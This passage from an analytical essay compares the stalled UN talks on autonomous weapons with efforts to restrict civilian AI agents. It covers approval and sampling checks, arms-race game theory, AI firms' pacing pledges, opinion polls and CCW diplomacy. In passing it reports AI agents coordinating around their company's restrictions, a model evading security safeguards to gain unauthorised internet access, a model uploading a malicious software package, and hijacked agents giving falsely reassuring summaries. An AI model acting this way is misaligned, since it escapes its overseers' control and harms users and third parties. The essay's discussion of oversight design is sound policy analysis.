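These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic sells the agent it studied and used Claude to classify the data. The company also can't see what happens elsewhere in its customers' systems, so it may count an action as unsupervised when someone checks it later. Independent researchers would struggle to repeat the study because the companies that run the models hold most of the records.

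### Fewer approvals and better ones

Civilian AI agents most resemble autonomous weapons where people must approve many similar suggestions and nearly all of them seem fine. But an office can prevent or correct mistakes in ways that a missile crew can't, such as by delaying a payment until the morning, restoring a deleted file from a backup or checking a sample of yesterday's work. A missile crew has little time to decide and can't undo shooting down an aircraft.

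Office workers who supervise agents have the opposite problem, because they have too many actions to approve. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person spends two minutes on each, reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours. If 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reviewing only those eight would take 16 minutes and give the person more control over the actions that matter than trying to approve everything.

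This works only if someone sorts the actions correctly, and the agent shouldn't be the only one to do it. Actions that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as with the agent that could both read private messages and post on social media. Reversing an action also doesn't always undo the harm. A company can delete a confidential file from a public website after an hour, but people may already have read it.

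Sampling can replace most approvals when the work is reversible. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its changes to customer records. An employee who checks 50 changes at random has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one error. With 150 changes, the chance is about 95%. Once she finds an error, she can pause the agent and search for others. Sampling is much less useful against a rare fault that does its damage in one day, like the faulty update at the clinics.

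A cap on the number of actions can also limit what an agent does between checks. Norway and Nigeria wanted the GGE's text to limit the number of engagements an autonomous weapon may carry out, and Norway suggested that a human would have to authorise the weapon again once it reached the limit. Similarly, a company could require its agent to stop after correcting 50 customer records and wait until someone has checked a sample. This would make standing approval safer without going back to requiring the agent to ask at every step.

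### Time, information, authority and audit

A human control requirement needs to specify the conditions in which a person makes a decision, because a signature shows only that she made one. The first condition is enough time. If comparing an invoice with a delivery record takes two minutes, the wholesaler's employee who approved 300 payments in ten minutes would have needed ten hours to check them all. A law should require a company to measure how long a proper check takes and provide enough staff, but it needn't set the same number of minutes for every decision.

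The employee needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent has misread an invoice, its summary will probably repeat the mistake, and if an attacker has hijacked the agent, the summary may be falsely reassuring. She should be able to open the original invoice and the delivery record herself. She also needs to know which kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make, or she may spend her two minutes checking the wrong thing, as the officer in Gaza apparently did.

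An employee's authority to stop an AI agent depends partly on what happens if she does nothing. A veto system lets the agent go ahead unless she objects in time, while an approval system makes it wait for her consent. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes two British defence scientists, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who want weapons to require human input at specific steps of targeting. Missile defence often can't wait for that input, but a payment usually can. The employee also needs to be able to refuse without her manager punishing her for being slow, and to stop the agent halfway through a task without leaving the accounts in disorder.

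Auditors have to test whether people catch mistakes, because the approval rate doesn't measure that. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The wholesaler could mix 20 false invoices into a month's payments, have the bank block any that are approved, and count how many its employees refuse. If they caught only three, a regulator could treat the approval step as a formality and require the company to give them more time, better information or fewer payments to check. An army can run this kind of test only in exercises and simulations, where people know that nobody will die.

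## Can public pressure outweigh the gains from autonomy?

Checking a machine's work takes up time that armies and companies hope to save by using it. Two minutes per invoice adds up to many hours in an office with thousands of invoices, and a delay of a few seconds can be fatal on a ship under attack. Competition also discourages checking, because whoever keeps a human in charge may lose to a rival who doesn't. Campaigners have tried to counter these incentives with public opinion, so far with very little effect. Most people in their polls oppose autonomous weapons, even in the United States and Russia, whose governments resist a treaty.

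### What armies gain

Air defence crews rely on software because missiles leave them so little time to react. In Ukraine, the main reason for relying on software is jamming. A pilot steers an attack drone by radio, and a jammer near the target can cut the link during the last few hundred metres. If software holds the drone on course, it can still hit the target after losing the link. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than one and a half drones to hit one vehicle instead of almost seven, an advantage it is hard to imagine a general giving up during a war.

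A drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the American or UN definition if its operator picked the vehicle it attacks. But jamming gives an army a reason to let the software look for the vehicle, since the operator may lose the video feed before finding one. Both sides in Ukraine avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable limits the drone's range, though, and each drone still needs a pilot.

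Autonomous weapons spread faster than the talks on restricting them advanced. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish whether any of them had selected a person to attack on its own. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW for almost eight years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they took another four and a half years to approve even a provisional definition.

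### The race as a game

Fear of a rival can make a government build a weapon it would prefer nobody had. Suppose two powers, A and B, each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. Each cell in this table shows hypothetical payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −3 by holding back. A does better by building either way, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back.

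If the weapon is nearly useless, or so repugnant that its owner loses allies and votes, building it alone might be worth −1 instead of 2. Neither side would then want to break a mutual ban, as long as it trusted the other to keep it. Blinding lasers came close to fitting this case, as did landmines once armies had substitutes. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lamberth and Scharre, similarly argues that a country's interest in arms control depends on how it weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness.

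A ban on a valuable weapon can also last, if the two powers face each other year after year and can catch cheating. Suppose each holds back until it catches the other building, and then builds for good. A cheater gains *g* each year until the other side notices, and loses *d* each year after that. If a payoff next year counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, and the other side takes *k* years to notice, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

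δᵏ ≥ *g* / (*g* + *d*)

In the table, *g* is 2 and *d* is 1. With δ at 0.9, the ban holds if each side can catch the other within three years. If the weapon becomes twice as valuable, they have only two years. This is a problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a software update can turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one, and a rival might not find out until a war starts. The war in Ukraine has probably also made *g* look larger.

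The payoffs also depend on what governments believe. If A became convinced that a race would be worse than losing one, say −5 instead of −1, it would hold back even if B built. An arms race that seems inevitable may only reflect what governments currently think of the risks, and experts can sometimes change governments' views.

### Maas's lessons from nuclear weapons

In a 2019 article comparing military AI with nuclear weapons, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that organised communities of experts can bring about arms control. In the 1960s, for example, American scientists and strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would only make the other side build more missiles. They eventually persuaded their own government and helped persuade the Soviet one, and the two countries limited such defences by treaty in 1972. The AI researchers who signed the 2015 open letter tried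 something similar, but they haven't convinced the major military powers that autonomous weapons would make them less safe.

Maas also argued that norms, once institutions support them, can slow the spread of a weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Norms are not the only reason, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. A drone needs neither, so limiting the spread of autonomous weapons would depend more on norms.

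His last argument is about "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts affect each other too quickly for anyone to step in. He expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to them, and concluded that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. The 2003 incidents in which Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft support his view. His argument challenges those who would allow autonomous weapons under human control, but it could also help the campaign, since a government that expects accidents has more to fear from an arms race.

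### What companies gain

For civilian agents, the saving from removing a human reviewer is easier to calculate. A reviewer paid €30 an hour who spends two minutes on each of 1,000 actions costs about €1,000. A competitor that skips the review can charge less, and its customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong.

Anthropic's study of its own agents showed that many users already let them work unsupervised. The agents are also capable enough to make this tempting. OpenAI's agents could coordinate a way around the company's restrictions, which is alarming, but agents that can do that can also do a lot of useful work unattended.

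The companies that build the agents are also racing each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make AI's risks more acute. By contrast, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI also expects countries to have a growing stake in the most capable systems.

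Several people inside the AI race have asked for help slowing it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot (*Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). Axios headlined an article by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. These examples fit the table, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gladly hold back if its rivals did too but won't do much alone.

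### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic did briefly hold back alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files needed to copy it. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

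Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay that long would be almost half of a three-month lead.

If one forecast is roughly right, a company can give up weeks of its own lead and postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the group's model to estimate that the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

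Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that keeping this promise during a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is a check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence. They explain that the delay is short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might give "an extra year or two".

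Judging Anthropic's pause by its length may be unfair, because Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could help a lot. But outsiders can't easily tell what the pause changed, which is a smaller version of the verification problem in the weapons talks. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), which quoted the announcement, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

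*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) asked whether competitors would follow, and it is too early to know. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Both companies say that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Some of their customers were also concerned, according to the headline of Hornstein's article in The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Neither company withdrew any agents from sale, so the delays are evidence of whether companies will build more capable models more slowly, but little evidence of whether they would stop selling autonomous ones.

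Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why Anthropic might rationally refuse to stop altogether. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they develop it quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. They would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But the leaders of every company can reason this way, even though only one company can be the safest.

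Amodei also thinks a company can draw its rivals into better behaviour. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The weapons campaign never had this kind of pressure, because armies don't compete for staff in this way. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects that some recruits name a practice only to seem like a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself.

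The usual objection to slowing down in the United States is competition from China. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. But Lifland and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. In the weapons table, A's restraint doesn't slow B, so the loss from holding back should be smaller here than the loss of 3 in that table. Lifland still thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary.

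### What the polls found

Ipsos has polled people in many countries about autonomous weapons. The campaign commissioned the later polls, and all of them found more opposition than support.

| Poll | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Published January 2019 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 2020 | 28 | about 62% | about 21% | 17% |

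The first two rows come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). The last is calculated from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), which reports that 75% of people with a firm opinion were opposed. Nearly 19,000 people took part in the 2020 poll, but in ten of the 28 countries they were richer and more likely to be online than the general population. The list of countries also changed between polls, so the rise in opposition from 56% to 62% may not reflect a change in opinion. In Turkey, opposition fell from 78% to 73% between the last two polls.

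Opinion varied widely by country. In the 2019 results, half of the Indians who answered supported the weapons, as did 41% of Israelis. According to Amnesty International USA, 52% of Americans, 59% of Russians and 60% of Chinese were opposed. A government that blocks a treaty is therefore often ignoring its own public. It can do so because people who oppose a weapon in a poll may not change their vote over it.

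The campaign also has a legal reason to cite polls. Under the Martens Clause, a principle of the laws of war since 1899, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners argue that a weapon may already be illegal if most people find it abhorrent.

### How easily people change their answers

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim about public conscience by surveying Americans. A majority opposed the weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel who answered. Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, questioned how firm that opposition was, using two survey experiments that varied what Americans read before they answered. They were more supportive of developing the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing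 to use them if this would protect American troops. Horowitz later said in a talk reported by The Colgate Maroon-News that once adversaries are deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away".

Carpenter objected to the conditions Horowitz had added to her survey question, such as that the weapon works better than the alternatives, in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz called her survey "path-breaking" but defended his approach in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Carpenter's survey is better evidence of what people believe before anyone argues with them, which the campaign's legal argument probably needs. Horowitz's is a better guide to what they will say once a government has told them that the enemy already has the weapon and that their soldiers need it.

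Horowitz's result matters in the two-player game. Suppose voters punish a government that builds autonomous weapons, with a political penalty of 3. Building alone is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, so a government whose rival holds back will hold back too. But if the rival builds, voters become more forgiving and the penalty falls to 1. Building is then worth −1 − 1 = −2, which is still better than the −3 from being the only one without the weapons. With these numbers, public pressure can keep an existing ban in place but can't create one after a rival has deployed. The pressure also has to work in both countries, and Russian and Chinese voters can't easily remove their governments.

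*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, used experiments with a large sample of Americans to test how concerns about accidents, responsibility and human dignity affect support for autonomous weapons. Support depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones, and there was only limited evidence that concern about dignity made people more opposed. This counts against Rosert and Sauer's expectation that the public would respond more strongly to dignity. In the Ipsos poll, however, 66% of opponents were worried that the weapons would "cross a moral line". People may sincerely hold the moral view without becoming more opposed when a researcher reminds them of it, whereas evidence about accidents is more likely to be new to them.

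A further experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, compared the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were the most supportive overall. Campaigners could therefore use one message about accidents almost everywhere, but they would lose support if the weapons became more accurate.

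### What "killer robots" did for the campaign

The campaign needed a memorable name because its subject is abstract. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, describe its launch in London, where a "friendly" robot crossed Parliament Square handing out bumper stickers. They were puzzled that campaigners had chosen this issue, since it had no identifiable victims, no simple message and no government willing to lead. They attribute the choice mainly to the careers of professional campaigners, who had worked together against earlier weapons and looked for new issues that suited their skills. If they are right, the number of organisations in the coalition is a poor measure of how much the public cares about autonomous weapons.

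Critics have called the phrase "killer robots" a scare tactic. Carpenter tested this in her 2013 survey by using the phrase with only some participants. She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that it made no difference to their opinions, though it did seem to affect media coverage. The name appears to have brought the campaign attention without making people more hostile to the weapons.

Science fiction itself may have had more influence. In another survey experiment on Americans, published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, particularly if the researchers had just reminded them of such films. The link with past viewing is only a correlation, since people who fear armed machines may also choose to watch films about them. ICDS (2018), an Estonian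 think tank, quotes Paul Scharre as saying he was continually struck by how much the Terminator films influenced the debate.

The Terminator films made autonomous weapons easy to recognise as an issue, but also made them seem like a problem for the future. A ship's gun or a small drone with a camera looks nothing like the robots in the films, so a government can condemn killer robots and still buy both. Some critics of AI agents run the same risk when they talk mainly about superintelligence. A company can agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet and still sell agents that mistakenly delete people's email and empty their bank accounts.

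### Victims and users

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. An organisation that wanted a ban had commissioned this second poll, as with the weapons polls. Neither figure measures attitudes to ordinary agents, and someone who fears superintelligence can still be happy to let an agent book their holiday.

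Hornstein says the companies' own pledges to slow down made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington aware of the risks in 2026. Photographs of landmine survivors drew public sympathy, but the AI incidents, though serious, gave the public few victims to sympathise with. The break-in at Hugging Face hit a company, and Gangwar mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

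Public pressure can be much more effective when there are identifiable victims. In October 2025 California adopted a law on companion chatbots, after parents of teenagers who had died by suicide sued AI companies and spoke publicly about their children. The law requires safeguards for these chatbots but doesn't ban them. If an AI agent caused a death or wiped out the savings of thousands of families, legislators would probably act quickly too, but they would probably regulate the specific failure rather than autonomy in general.

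A ban on agents would also have opponents that a ban on weapons never had. Few voters outside a war zone such as Ukraine would notice if their army gave up autonomous weapons, though soldiers' families might. Anyone who uses an agent to answer email or fix a website would notice its absence within a day. A legislator who proposed a ban would hear from these users first, because they benefit directly while much of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face.

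Workers who lose their jobs to agents could add to public pressure against autonomy. They know who they are, they vote, and unions already represent some of them, so they have more political influence than the future victims of a weapon. But they want to keep their jobs, and limits on autonomy might not save those jobs.

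## Which institutions could adopt and enforce a restriction?

Public opinion can restrict a weapon or an AI agent only through an institution that makes rules. The weapons campaign has worked mostly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one of 128 governments can block a decision. Parliaments, courts and regulators can restrict civilian AI agents without unanimity, and some laws already restrict them.

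### How the consensus rule works

If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the same text would be almost certain to pass. Real governments influence each other, and a small one rarely holds out alone, so the outcome depends mostly on a few large powers. Those powers can keep objecting until the others give in, even if they persuade no one.

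The CCW's member states last restricted a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. They added a protocol in 2003, but it only obliges governments to deal with explosives left behind after a war.

Many governments had hoped that the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 would open treaty negotiations, but the consensus rule allowed opponents to block them. Russia, the United States and India were among the opponents. The conference instead gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

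In 2023, two years later, the parties went slightly further and gave the GGE a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ..." (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft text that resembled parts of a treaty, provided it did not call the instrument a treaty.

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair called the agreed elements a "monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Both descriptions seem fair, since 128 governments accepted a common text, but the reluctant ones first removed much of what would have made it demanding.

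The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the GGE should continue, which left open whether anyone would negotiate. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several more years, with extra sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Austria had already argued that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing. Panama doubted that a group with such a mandate was worth its cost and suggested limiting it to five days of meetings.

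### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty brought two proposals to the Seventh Review Conference, which ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

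A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028 early in the week. The table follows the wording from there, as Løvold reconstructed it.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | "Negotiate" | A "protocol" |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
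| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Russia objected last to the word "negotiate", but losing that word may have mattered less than losing "protocol". The CCW makes binding law through protocols, whereas an instrument can be a declaration. Diplomats can "elaborate" a treaty without a mandate to "negotiate" one. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one five years later. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" was also serious, because the phrase would have committed the talks to the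 two-tier approach.

The mandate has still advanced in one sense. The group was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now it is to elaborate the instrument. At that pace, the CCW might reach a protocol in the 2030s. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* was more hopeful, saying that a protocol "remains a possibility".

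### Who wanted what

Russia used procedural tactics as well as arguments. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that, on the eve of the conference, diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observer organisations speak. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia did keep out observers, including the European Union, and the talks continued informally to get around its veto. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

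People who followed the talks describe the United States' role differently. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for gradually weakening the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026)). The two accounts are compatible because the United States wanted an agreement without binding rules, and Russia's refusals helped it get one.

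China was more accommodating, and the Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China gave up little by taking this position, because a protocol using the narrow definition it proposed in 2018 would restrict hardly any weapons, and no protocol could be adopted without its consent.

The same report lists European and NATO states as supportive or willing, but also names the United Kingdom, France and Germany among those resisting a binding law. Stanciuc's account, based on Politico's reporting, explains part of this. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument". A government can support a text called a protocol and still try to keep the difficult parts voluntary. Russia's veto may also have spared some governments from showing how much they would accept.

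The pro-treaty group accepted the weak mandate in the final hours because it feared leaving with nothing. The consensus rule gives its members a veto too, but using it would have left them with no official process, which is a much worse outcome for them than for Russia.

A group of government experts will now work on the instrument and report back in 2028. The result could become a protocol only if every party consented. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could let one pass and stay out. Russia has still worked hard to prevent one, which suggests it worries that others could hold it to the standard even without a legal obligation.

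### Votes in the General Assembly

No government has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament before the full Assembly does, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2026. The committee votes in favour numbered 164 in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 (according to Stop Killer Robots) and 163 on 29 October 2026 (according to Løvold). In the full Assembly, 152 members voted in favour in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 in 2025.

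Support for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has been very broad but hasn't grown, while the resolutions have become more demanding. The first asked the Secretary-General for a report, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third told the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the first two and against the third, so the resolutions lost their most powerful supporter as they came closer to asking for a treaty.

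These resolutions aren't binding. A government can vote for one in October and resist a protocol in November, so the 163 votes don't show that 163 governments would accept limits on their armies. But the Assembly can open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty by majority vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3.

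### Leaving a blocked forum

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW, a move known as a venue shift. In October 1996, five months after the CCW had adopted its weak mine protocol, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them, though under a consensus rule it could have blocked the treaty until it did.

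Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until a civilian picks them up. When the CCW's Review Conference refused to negotiate on them in November 2006, Norway started its own process. Supporters met in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had this kind of speed in mind when she told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

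The CCW kept discussing cluster munitions, and in 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a milder protocol there. About 50 states rejected it because it would have legitimised weapons their own treaty banned. Supporters of a ban can therefore also use the consensus rule to block a weaker agreement, if they already have a stronger treaty elsewhere. The pro-treaty group in November 2026 had no such treaty.

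Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, concludes that states serious about the issue will have to leave the CCW. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had already written that the CCW has long had difficulty reaching consensus on bold action. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could include firm prohibitions and would not need Russia's agreement. It might also influence companies in countries that don't join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States never joined the treaty banning them.

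At the preparatory meeting in September, several governments argued against a move. India warned against parallel sets of rules, and South Korea wanted all major states involved. South Africa's objection carries more weight because the country wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but still thought splitting the talks across several forums would deepen the divisions.

The bigger problem is that a treaty without the main military powers leaves its members facing enemies who never joined. In 2023 the United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions to use against Russia, which was already using its own. None of the three belongs to the treaty banning them. Lithuania left that treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. These governments gave up bans on weapons of fairly limited military value once they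 felt threatened. Autonomous weapons are likely to be more useful to them, so they would have more reason to leave a ban on those.

Non-members would also be harder to shame than those that use mines or cluster bombs, which leave evidence in the ground.

A separate treaty still looks worthwhile for weapons designed to attack people, which many armies may be able to do without. It could require members to prosecute companies and individuals who make or sell such weapons, which matters more as the parts become cheaper. It would do much less to restrict the drones and missile defences that large armies want for fighting each other. Governments could start negotiating it while the talks in Geneva continue, as Norway did with cluster munitions.

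### What the campaign achieved without a treaty

The campaign can point to growing diplomatic support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all parties. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own monitoring project, so the two sources are not independent, but anyone can check the public declarations.

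Governments that reject a treaty now seldom dispute the need for human control, but they argue about what form it should take. Russia called human control an important element of complying with the law, but insisted that each state should choose the method. This commitment is weak, but critics can cite it when an army can't explain who chose a target.

It is much harder to show that the campaign changed any weapon. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in the same week that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, so the directive can't have been a response to the campaign, which had barely begun. No major army is known to have given up an autonomous weapon because of the talks. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Armies might have moved even faster without the campaign, but nobody can check this.

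António Guterres leaves office at the end of the year without the binding rules he wanted. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the November mandate a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It may have been a diplomatic achievement, since the talks had nearly failed on the first morning, but it places no new restrictions on weapons before 2028.

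### Who can restrict a civilian agent

No equivalent of the consensus rule applies to civilian AI agents. The European Union can usually pass a law if Parliament and at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, agree. A court can decide a case without the company's consent. Passing a law is harder in the United States, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but no single senator can block a bill indefinitely.

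These institutions have already made many rules that apply to agents, most of which don't mention them. The table sorts the rules by whether they apply because a machine acted alone or only because something went wrong.

| Lever | What brings it into play | Does it reach autonomy as such? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Chinese data protection law | A machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects a person | Yes, for those decisions |
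| EU payment rules | Someone makes an electronic payment | Yes, for many consumer payments |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A company offers a very capable model | Partly, as one factor in classifying the model |
| China's rules on generative AI | A company offers a service to the public | No |
| California's law on frontier AI | A large developer's model poses a catastrophic risk | Only in combination with severe harm |
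| Product liability | A defective product injures someone or destroys property | No |
| Conditions set by shops, payment firms and cloud providers | An agent uses the service | Sometimes |

### Rules about decisions made by a machine alone

The oldest of these rules come closest to what critics of autonomy want. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people can usually still demand that a human review the decision. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people a comparable right to refuse solely automated decisions about their major interests.

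Both laws follow the weapons campaign's original approach of singling out important decisions. They apply to simple and advanced software alike, so they cover an agent that refuses someone a loan whether or not it can write code.

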